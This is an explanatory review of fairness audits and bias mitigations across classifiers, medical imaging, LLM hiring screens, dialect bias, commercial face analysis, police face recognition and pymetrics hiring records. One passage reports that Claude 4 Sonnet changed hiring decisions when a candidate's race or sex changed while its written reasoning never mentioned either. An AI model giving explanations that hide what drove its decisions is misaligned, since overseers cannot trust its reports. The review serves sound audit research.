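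Chen, Li and colleagues call this a zero-sum result. They contrast it with earlier experiments on image and text models, in which mitigations closed gaps by making results worse for everyone, or by harming the best-off group without helping the worst-off. In their own experiments, the disadvantaged group benefited. More of its qualified members got the favourable outcome in 55.5% of cases, but in 60.9% the models also approved more people who did not qualify. A mistaken approval may help a job applicant, but it is less likely to help a borrower who cannot repay the loan.

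Applying the newest of the eight mitigations only to the disadvantaged group kept that group's gains without reducing the advantaged group's selection rate, and overall accuracy was about the same. It did this by selecting about one more person in every hundred than when the mitigation applied to everyone. A lender might accept the extra selections, but an employer with ten vacancies can't hire more than ten people.

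Levelling down can also happen with this kind of data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* tested four mitigations on records from a large US Census Bureau survey, using tasks such as predicting income and employment. When a mitigation narrowed the race gap or the sex gap by at least one percentage point, the paper checked whether combinations of race and sex had fared worse. They fared worse if the gap between them grew by a point or if accuracy for the worst-served combination fell by half a point.

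They had fared worse in 69.9% of cases. Rerunning the ordinary model with a different random seed and sample, and no mitigation, produced the same pattern in 55.0% of comparable cases. Almost all the excess over this baseline came from one method, threshold optimisation, which gives each group its own cutoff to equalise error rates. The figure was 94.2% for threshold optimisation and 46.9% for the other three methods combined, which is below the baseline.

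Threshold optimisation reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Moving a cutoff adds no information about anyone, so it can only equalise the quality of predictions across groups by making them worse for the groups the model predicts more accurately. Part of the loss arises because this method maximises balanced accuracy, which counts both outcomes equally, while the other methods maximise ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy still fell, by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points for the worst-served combination.

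A careful developer would rarely use these models, because accuracy was within one point of the ordinary model's in only 1.7% of the cases where threshold optimisation narrowed a gap. In those cases, combinations of race and sex fared worse 61.7% of the time, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

A very similar technique, equalised odds processing, looked safest in the earlier table and reduced accuracy by only 1.7%. The two experiments used different data, groups and objectives, so it's hard to say what explains the contrast. But counting how often other gaps grow is a poor way to detect levelling down, because a method that makes predictions worse for everyone can narrow every gap at once.

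### Fairness at a new hospital

A mitigation may also work only on the population the developer tested. For *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Each model predicted either one of three conditions or the absence of any abnormality. The researchers compared ordinary training with five alternatives designed to reduce gaps or make models more robust.

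With ordinary training, the rate at which models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some of the alternative training methods closed this gap on the original test, which used Boston patients, with little loss of overall performance.

However, among models that decide whether an X-ray is normal, those with smaller error-rate gaps had larger calibration gaps, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.85 depending on the attribute. This is the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved in theory. An audit of error rates alone would record the improvement and miss the larger calibration gaps.

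Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere in the United States and from Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed better overall in Boston also did so elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, models with smaller age gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere (correlation 0.98). For collapsed lungs, models that were fairer across combinations of race and sex in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere (correlation −0.50). Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had negative correlations and three had weak positive ones. In the other eight, models that were fairer in Boston were usually fairer elsewhere too.

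In a test on Stanford patients, one model trained on Stanford X-rays wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On Boston patients, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, opening a gap that the Stanford test could not have revealed.

A developer may be able to reduce this risk without data from the next hospital. Models trained on X-rays pick up signs of a patient's age, sex and race even when that isn't part of their task. Yang and colleagues found that the models whose internal features contained the least information about these traits often had the smallest gaps at new sites.

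### How a name-swap test works

Researchers usually test language models for hiring discrimination by changing only the applicant's name. The method comes from field experiments in which economists sent employers fictitious applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, in these steps:

1. Collect about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs.
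2. For each job, create four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair have the same education, work history, age and sex, but one has a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans.
3. Show the model one candidate at a time, tell it to act as a hiring manager, and have it answer yes or no to a phone interview.
4. Find the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers, and count how often each name won.

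GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The White-sounding name won 953 times and the Black-sounding name 443 times. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, so the model invited White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. This is a little more than the 1.6 points that economists had found among large US employers. If race made no difference, each name should win about half of the split pairs. The usual test for this is McNemar's:

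χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant, so chance can't explain the difference.

Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on either attribute. Models that leaned towards White names also tended to lean towards men, which suggests that the two gaps have a common cause. One exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. It had no significant racial gap but favoured women by 5.8 points, the largest gap of any kind in the study, so an auditor who tested it only for race would have passed it.

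The average can also hide how much names affect individuals. The small model Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black candidates by 3 points overall, but it gave different answers for the two candidates in 15% of pairs. Many of those differences went against the Black candidate. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with race, because language models can change their answers after any small edit to a prompt.

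### What a name-swap test cannot see

Both candidates in a pair have the same qualifications, so a name-swap test can't detect a rule that disadvantages a group through its qualifications. If a model rejects everyone with a career break, it treats a man and a woman with the same break identically and passes. But if more women than men have career breaks, it will reject more women. A model can therefore pass a name-swap test and fail a test of the impact ratio among real applicants.

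Names also reveal little about disability and only roughly indicate age. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of field experiments on human employers, which found discrimination against older and disabled candidates at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed awards related to disability. Names can suggest education, income or citizenship as well as race, so a gap in how names are treated may not be purely racial.

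Most tests also look at a single decision. Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation for each of 2,484 anonymised résumés. They made 12 versions of each résumé, changing the names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words but keeping the work history, education and skills the same. All five models estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The suggested jobs differed much less, with management jobs suggested slightly more often for men.

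Part of the salary gap came from wording, since the researchers described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When they used the same words for both on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Later models in one experiment tended to prefer women for interviews, while models in another gave men higher salaries. The experiments used different models and résumés, but an audit of interviews alone could easily miss a gap in pay.

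### Adding realistic detail

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed racial and gender gaps in name-swap tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with four versions of the instruction. They then kept the instruction and made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

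When given details from Meta, three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same résumé. In the smaller Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Asking the three leading models to reason in writing before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women. The gap remained after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity, which they had suspected were the cause.

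Reading the models' explanations did not help either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

All the tests included the instruction, so they don't show whether it caused the gap or moved it somewhere else, or whether the gap would have been larger or smaller without it. They do show that a model can pass a simple test and then fail when given the kind of detail that real employers would use.

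Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal activity. They used a separate set of invented decisions to find the patterns of activity that distinguish Black from White people and men from women. While the model read a résumé, they held its activity along these patterns at the midpoint between the two groups in each pair. This reduced the gap to below 2.5 points in every scenario, and usually to below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

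Some models also favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The fix was not built for this cue, but it reduced the gap too, because this untested disparity depended on the same internal representation of race as the tested one. The researchers did not check age, disability or other ethnic groups. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of closed commercial models don't normally have.

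### Open and hidden prejudice

A model may stop expressing prejudice when asked about a group directly, yet still treat the group's members differently. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English. They asked models to describe the writer of each text, without mentioning race. Models attributed more negative traits to writers of African American English and suggested less prestigious jobs for them.

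The preprint of that study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), compares GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback about its answers. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the later model's descriptions were much more favourable, but its judgements based on dialect had not visibly changed. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The result is consistent with developers improving what people look at and leaving the rest unchanged, but it doesn't show that reducing open prejudice made hidden prejudice worse.

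Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, applied a mitigation and measured its effects elsewhere. They asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with equivalent meanings for traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. All three rated the African American English versions less favourably. The difference was generally larger when the models saw both tweets together, as they might when ranking candidates. In DeepSeek-V3, the average size of the effect increased by 52%.

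They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, using only tweets rated one at a time. When the retrained model rated tweets this way, the gap shrank for six of the 12 traits. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence and laziness, although most of these changes were small. An audit that only presented tweets one at a time would have missed the increases in the side-by-side comparisons.

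The two dialect studies seem to disagree about open prejudice, but they tested different things. One asked models what African Americans are like, while Kondapally and colleagues told models which dialect a tweet was written in. They found that this label often increased the bias, and concluded that developers have not solved the problem. However, the increase occurred mainly when models compared tweets side by side. When models rated tweets separately, the label reduced the bias in two of the three models.

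Other dialect problems persist in more recent tests. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models were more likely to continue a passage of African American English in standard English than in the dialect itself. Adjusting the models' internal activity reduced this tendency about twice as much as the best alternative, and largely preserved their fluency in standard English.

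Word-association tests show a similar pattern. Bai and colleagues gave models two names, such as John and Sara, and asked which one went with each word in a list that included "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), the preprint of their 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports stereotyped associations even in models that showed no bias on existing tests. *Could you be wrong* (2025) notes that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its answer to such a test when asked to reconsider it.

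It is less clear how these associations affect the way models treat people. The test adapts one that psychologists use on people, and *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a long debate about what that test measures. Simple models that learn only which words occur together reproduce similar associations. A model that links "kitchen" with Sara may be repeating a pattern in English text, and could still screen Sara's résumé fairly. The hiring experiments above are better evidence about decisions. As the 2026 paper's title indicates, letting a model reason before it answers also reduces some of these biases.

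### Reducing one stereotype at a time

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) report the language model experiment that most resembles the work on classifiers. They applied four mitigations to ten small models, each time targeting one type of stereotype (gender, race, religion or profession), and then measured all four types. In their test, a model reads a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and assigns probabilities to three continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something irrelevant.

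They combined the results into one score:

score = C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

C is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a relevant continuation above the irrelevant one. S is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above its opposite, so an unbiased model has an S of 50. The mitigations significantly improved the score for the targeted kind of stereotype in 20.6% of cases, and significantly worsened it for the others in 31.5%.

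These figures are weaker evidence of trade-offs than the title suggests, because a model can lose points without becoming more biased. If C is 90 and S is 60, the score is 72. If a mitigation reduces C to 80 and leaves S at 60, the score falls to 64, although the model prefers stereotypes as often as before. Three of the four mitigations also failed to reduce the targeted stereotypes in more than half of their runs. The experiments mostly showed that crude changes damage small models. Some untargeted stereotypes became weaker. Side effects in both directions were largest for religion, on which the test had only 78 questions.

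### Why a vendor may respond differently

Nearly all of these researchers found that some mitigations had side effects outside their target, and several found that untargeted groups or cues benefited. They disagree about how often harm occurs, partly because they count different things and only some measured how much results vary without mitigation. The results also depend heavily on the choice of method, which vendors make differently from researchers.

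Researchers apply each published method to every dataset and report the failures too, whereas a vendor can try several methods, discard those that reduce accuracy and release the best. This should prevent most of the severe levelling down, because customers would notice it, but it won't protect a group that the vendor never measures. A vendor can also collect better data, such as more X-rays from older patients. None of these experiments tried this, and it could improve results for some groups without worsening them for others.

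Vendors also have shortcuts that researchers have no reason to use. A company that expects a name-swap test could delete names before its model reads a résumé. It would then pass perfectly, because the two résumés in each pair would be identical. The model could still infer race from a college or club, as models did in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

None of these experiments included an audit, a deadline or a limited budget, so they cannot show whether a company that works on one disparity will neglect another.

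## Repeated tests of commercial face analysis products

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers publicly tested several companies' face analysis software and then tested some of it again. Unlike the controlled experiments, these tests provide evidence of what vendors did after an audit.

### The first audit and the retest

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. Each product took a photograph of a face and labeled it male or female. The companies sold this as an online service, so Buolamwini and Gebru could submit photographs as any customer could, without the companies' cooperation.

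In some of the test collections in use at the time, as few as 5.4% of the people were dark-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from photographs of members of parliament. They classed people as lighter-skinned or darker-skinned using the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatologists' classification of skin types, and divided each group by sex, which gave four intersectional subgroups. In May 2017 all three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

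The auditors sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, without company names, and published it with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two took about 190 days. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference in error rate between the best-served and worst-served subgroups, in percentage points.

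| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The three named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.50%, while neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men.

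The gaps narrowed without accuracy getting worse for lighter-skinned men, whose error rates were already very low and fell by up to 0.3 points. Microsoft and IBM attributed their improvements largely to better training data, though neither company gave much detail. None of the controlled experiments tried this remedy.

The audit probably prompted these changes, since the updates followed within months and both Microsoft and IBM referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced theirs. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The companies could also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph. The paper contained enough information to rebuild the benchmark, although the companies did not have the original.

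IBM's own figures show how much the choice of metric matters. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the benchmark, whereas the retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer.

### The same companies on other tasks

These products do more than label gender. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on five tasks in October 2019. Microsoft and Amazon had both released new versions after public audits of their gender classification. Nobody had publicly audited Clarifai.

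The researchers built a benchmark called CelebSET, with 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities. The celebrities are split evenly into four subgroups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The researchers allowed a margin of eight years for age estimates. The table gives the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups in percentage points, with the product's overall score in brackets.

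| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying gender | 0.25 (99.9%) | 0.50 (99.8%) | 19.10 (86.0%) |
| Estimating age | 29.47 (74.1%) | 29.10 (58.4%) | 11.21 (55.2%) |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 (98.7%) | 6.71 (87.3%) | 10.50 (95.0%) |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 (79.9%) | 9.75 (94.2%) | 3.00 (56.2%) |
| Finding the face | 4.25 (93.6%) | 0.75 (99.3%) | 0.50 (99.3%) |

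Microsoft's gender classifier made one mistake in 1,600 photographs and Amazon's made four. An auditor who tested only gender classification would have found almost no disparity in either product and missed gaps of 29 points in age estimation. All three products estimated age least accurately for darker-skinned women.

Raji and colleagues write that this "may imply" that public audits only give companies an incentive to fix disparities on the audited tasks. The incentive model predicts this when tasks compete for effort. But the test is much stronger evidence that a narrow audit can miss a large disparity than that audits steer companies' work.

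### Other explanations for the age gaps

Nobody had measured the age gaps before the audits, so the results can't show whether Microsoft and Amazon neglected age estimation or just made less progress on it.

Age is also harder to judge than gender, and all three products scored lowest on it. A product that is right 99.9% of the time can have only a very small accuracy gap between equal-sized groups, while one that is right 74% of the time can have a large one. Microsoft could therefore have worked equally hard on both tasks and still had a much larger gap in age.

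Clarifai had the smallest gap in age-estimation accuracy, but the published averages imply that it estimated age correctly in about 50% of photographs of darker-skinned women, compared with about 54% for Microsoft. Microsoft's gap was larger because it was right about 84% of the time for lighter-skinned women.

The benchmark was also small. Each subgroup had 400 photographs of only 20 celebrities, and software that misjudges someone's age in one photograph may well do so in another. The significance test used earlier would give a z of about 9 for Microsoft's age gap if all the photographs were independent, but only about 2.0, barely above the threshold of 1.96, if each celebrity counted once. The true figure is probably in between. Picking out the best and worst of four subgroups also makes a large difference more likely to arise by chance.

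The researchers also did not balance CelebSET by age. The lighter-skinned women were 32 on average and the darker-skinned women 37, so part of Microsoft's gap may come from this age difference. The researchers calculated each person's true age from the photograph's upload date, which may be later than the date it was taken.

The researchers chose these three companies because they offered the widest range of tasks. Clarifai was the only one that had not been publicly audited, but it may also differ from Microsoft and Amazon in many other ways, such as its budget or training data. Amazon and Clarifai had gaps of less than one point in finding faces, a task the earlier audits had not targeted. Gaps can therefore be small on tasks that have had no public audit, although nobody knows whether the companies reduced these gaps or they were always small.

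### A test that could settle the question

A decisive study would test many companies' products on every task before publishing anything. The researchers would then choose at random which companies' gender results to publish, and retest every company's products on every task about a year later.

Suppose the age gap fell by an average of 6 points at companies whose gender results were public and by 8 points at the others. Publication would then have reduced progress on age by 2 points. If the gap instead fell by 10 points at the companies with public results, publication would have helped with age as well. The age gap fell at both sets of companies in either case, so a study that didn't compare them would have recorded only an improvement.

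The researchers would need far more people than CelebSET includes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 65% accuracy, they would need about 330 people in each subgroup, with one photograph each. They would also need to balance the subgroups by age, use new photographs for the retest, and report each subgroup's accuracy as well as the gap.

Such a study would require withholding known disparities from the public for a year. Companies can also make a retest difficult. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall after *Actionable Auditing*. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to withdraw, retests of the remaining companies will make audits look more effective than they are.

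### People outside the categories

All of these tests sorted people into male and female, so they could not show how the software treated non-binary people or whether it made more errors on transgender people. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because a face analysis system locked them out of their accounts. CelebSET also has no children, and its subgroups include only celebrities whom fan websites listed as Black or white.

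Raji and colleagues also question whether companies should be improving gender classification at all. Software that infers gender from a face can reinforce stereotypes even when its answer is right, and it can't classify someone who is neither male nor female correctly. Greater accuracy could also make the software more useful for monitoring people. While companies continue to sell it, fewer errors on darker-skinned women are an improvement. But an error rate can't show whether the product should exist, and a good audit result may make it look approved. Raji and colleagues worried about US legislative proposals that would have made audits like these a condition for accrediting face recognition.

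Collecting more photographs of a neglected group may reduce the error rate for that group but also reduce its privacy, which none of these tests measured. To address the weaknesses that *Gender Shades* found, IBM built a collection of faces from Flickr photographs whose owners had not agreed to this use. Raji and colleagues also describe a start-up's deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect millions of citizens' faces.

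### False matches and misses in face recognition

Gender classification is a form of face analysis, which describes a face. Face recognition compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Progress on one may not carry over to the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests recognition software from companies around the world.

The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It makes a false match when it matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

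A large study that NIST published in 2019 found that false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. NIST pointed out at the time that a false match in a police search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. By contrast, a false non-match may only mean that someone has to try again to unlock a phone.

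The two errors also have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, false non-matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can raise them for dark-skinned people, and a badly angled camera can raise them for very tall or short people. False matches occur even in excellent photographs, so a better camera would do little to prevent them. They can arise when the training data contains too few people from a group.

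Some developers have narrowed the gaps since 2019, but NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports that most leading algorithms still have uneven error rates. The gaps are much larger for false matches than for false non-matches. False matches are generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young. One algorithm's false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. In the June talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) again presented rates that varied by country of birth, sex and age.

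Even very low rates matter when software searches a large database, because each search makes many comparisons. NIST gives an example with photographs of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, with no false matches between the sexes. For someone who is not in the database, the expected number of false matches per search is

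women: 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2

men: 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008

A thousand searches for women would produce about 200 false matches, compared with about 8 for men, although the database contains four times as many men.

In NIST's test of database searches, the gaps between groups varied widely by algorithm. One algorithm produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. These gaps come partly from the database, which held almost nine times as many East Asian women as West African women. The test covers only adults, does not compare age groups, and uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity.

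### The threshold in UK police searches

UK police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database. Each search compares an image of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, with the database's roughly 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software used for these searches.

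The study used photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so accuracy could hardly differ between groups. The results were very different when the study applied thresholds and also searched for people who were not in the database. In the table, a hit is a search that returned the right person among the top two candidates, and a false positive is a search for someone not in the database that returned anyone.

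| Threshold | Hits, Black people | Hits, white people | False positives, Black women | False positives, Black men | False positives, white women | False positives, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.8% | 96.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.2% | 98.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
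| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

An audit of hits alone would find a racial gap at a threshold of 0.90 and almost none at 0.80, while an audit of false positives alone would find a gap at 0.80 and almost none at 0.90. At 0.85, Black and white people had nearly the same hit rate, and the differences in false positives were too small to be statistically significant in a test of this size. But the overall hit rate at 0.85 was 97.4%, down from 99.0% at 0.80, so about one more search in 60 would miss someone who was in the database.

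The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of these results gives a hit rate of over 99% at the setting police use, and acknowledges that the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It does not give the threshold for that setting, but in the laboratory's test the hit rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where Black women had far more false positives than any other group.

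The effect also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the people whom the software wrongly returned as the top candidate. White men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of wrong top candidates. The test database held equal numbers of photographs from each group, so the shares in real searches will differ.

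The laboratory did not test whether human checks correct these errors. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer both review possible matches, and that police must find other evidence before they act. These checks should prevent many mistakes, but people are not very good at comparing strangers' faces. According to Grother, the best algorithms are far better at it. His talk includes two cases in which US police arrested the wrong man after a face recognition search.

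The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia. Its *Summary* (2025) of tests on that software reports settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. A report by the National Physical Laboratory (2025) examines differences in false positives at thresholds below 3052 and in hits at thresholds above 3981, on Idemia's scale. Police could choose a threshold between 3052 and 3981, though a test with a few hundred volunteers could miss a modest difference between groups.

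Police did not fix the disparity quickly after it was found. They were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the company was already selling version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, which also reports that the company's newer algorithms produce fewer false matches for the worst-affected group. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on documents also seen by the Guardian, reports that the bias had been known for over a year and that police forces had successfully lobbied against a measure to address it because it gave them fewer potential suspects. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, had regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies but learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement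 on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

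## Records from deployed systems, analysed narrowly and broadly

The face analysis tests used photographs that researchers had collected, and most of the hiring experiments used invented applicants. Records from a deployed system show what happened to real people. They also let a researcher compare audit scopes directly by analysing the same decisions narrowly and then broadly, so any difference between the two results comes from the analysis rather than the system.

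Companies rarely release records from their deployed systems. The largest set of hiring records that outsiders have analysed comes from pymetrics, the vendor that Northeastern University audited in 2020.

### How pymetrics screened applicants

People who applied to one of pymetrics' clients played 12 or 16 short online games based on psychological studies. The games were meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability, and nobody could win or lose them. pymetrics turned each person's play into a set of numbers, 64 of them in the version that Wilson and colleagues examined. It built a model for a client in these steps:

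1. The employees whom the client had chosen as examples played the games.
2. pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of past players, chosen to resemble likely applicants.
3. It trained a model to tell the employees' style of play from that of the comparison group.
4. It searched for the combination of game measures that predicted best with the least bias, and tested the result on its balanced set of past players whose race and sex it knew.
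5. If no model was both accurate enough and fair enough, pymetrics went back to the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples.

The finished model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and the standard version recommended those who scored above 0.5. According to Bommasani and colleagues, this was 58.2% of applicants for the average position. They count applicants who weren't recommended as rejected, because each position drew about 2,400 applications and a recruiter was unlikely to look beyond the recommended ones. pymetrics also stored each person's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days.

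### What the 2020 audit confirmed

Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern checked whether pymetrics' code did what the company said it did. They tried to slip biased models past the checks. They also read the code and found that it applied the four-fifths rule correctly to all the groups in scope. The company used data on race and sex only to choose among models and test them, not as inputs to the models.

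The auditors also looked for bias in how pymetrics handled incomplete games. It replaced missing values with the median for all players, which could distort the scores of a group that plays differently. In one test, men and women differed significantly on 30 of the 64 measures. But when the auditors filled in the missing values in other ways and retested one client's model, the model still passed the four-fifths rule at every pass mark up to the 80th percentile.

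In their final report to pymetrics, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote that the company "passed this audit", subject to the limits they listed. Northeastern University published the report on its *Algorithm Audits* page, with one section removed to protect trade secrets. It also published the contract, the budget and an agreement in which the lead auditor promised not to work for pymetrics' competitors. Anyone can therefore check what the two sides agreed to leave out of the audit.

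Wilson and colleagues report that the vendor, pymetrics, was interested in examining combinations of race and sex. But the parties kept to the legal categories because a company that picks a less accurate model to meet a standard the law does not set could face a legal dispute.

The auditors could not test whether the balanced set of past players, who had all volunteered their race and sex, resembled the applicants for a particular job. They considered pymetrics' re-tests on real applicants a reasonable safeguard because the company said it replaced any model that failed.

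### The same applications, pooled and by position

Bommasani and colleagues' records, which cover December 2018 to December 2022, contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but not veto its findings.

Bommasani and colleagues pooled the applications and found that the models had recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants. The impact ratio was about 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold, and no other racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. Co-author Sarah Bana told HR Dive that the vendor had earlier published aggregated audits to show that its tools had no measurable bias.

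Even the pooled figures show a gap of 5.8 percentage points between Black and White applicants. The paper's percentages imply about 155,000 applications from Black applicants and 640,000 from White applicants. With groups that large, the gap gives a z-score of about 40, so the pooled analysis found no adverse impact only because the ratio was above 0.8.

The researchers then calculated the ratios separately for each position that had enough data:

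| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The positions with adverse impact on Black applicants made up about a tenth of the positions tested but received 26% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a news summary by the research team, gives the 26% as a share of applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications.

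These 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants. The models would have had to recommend 11,513 more of these to match the group with the highest selection rate in each position, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. The pooled gap of 5.8 points amounts to a shortfall of about 9,000 recommendations across all applications from Black applicants. The shortfall in the 82 positions alone was larger, which suggests that results in other positions partly offset it. The comparison is rough because the pooled gap is measured against White applicants, while the gap in the 82 positions is measured against whichever group had the highest selection rate.

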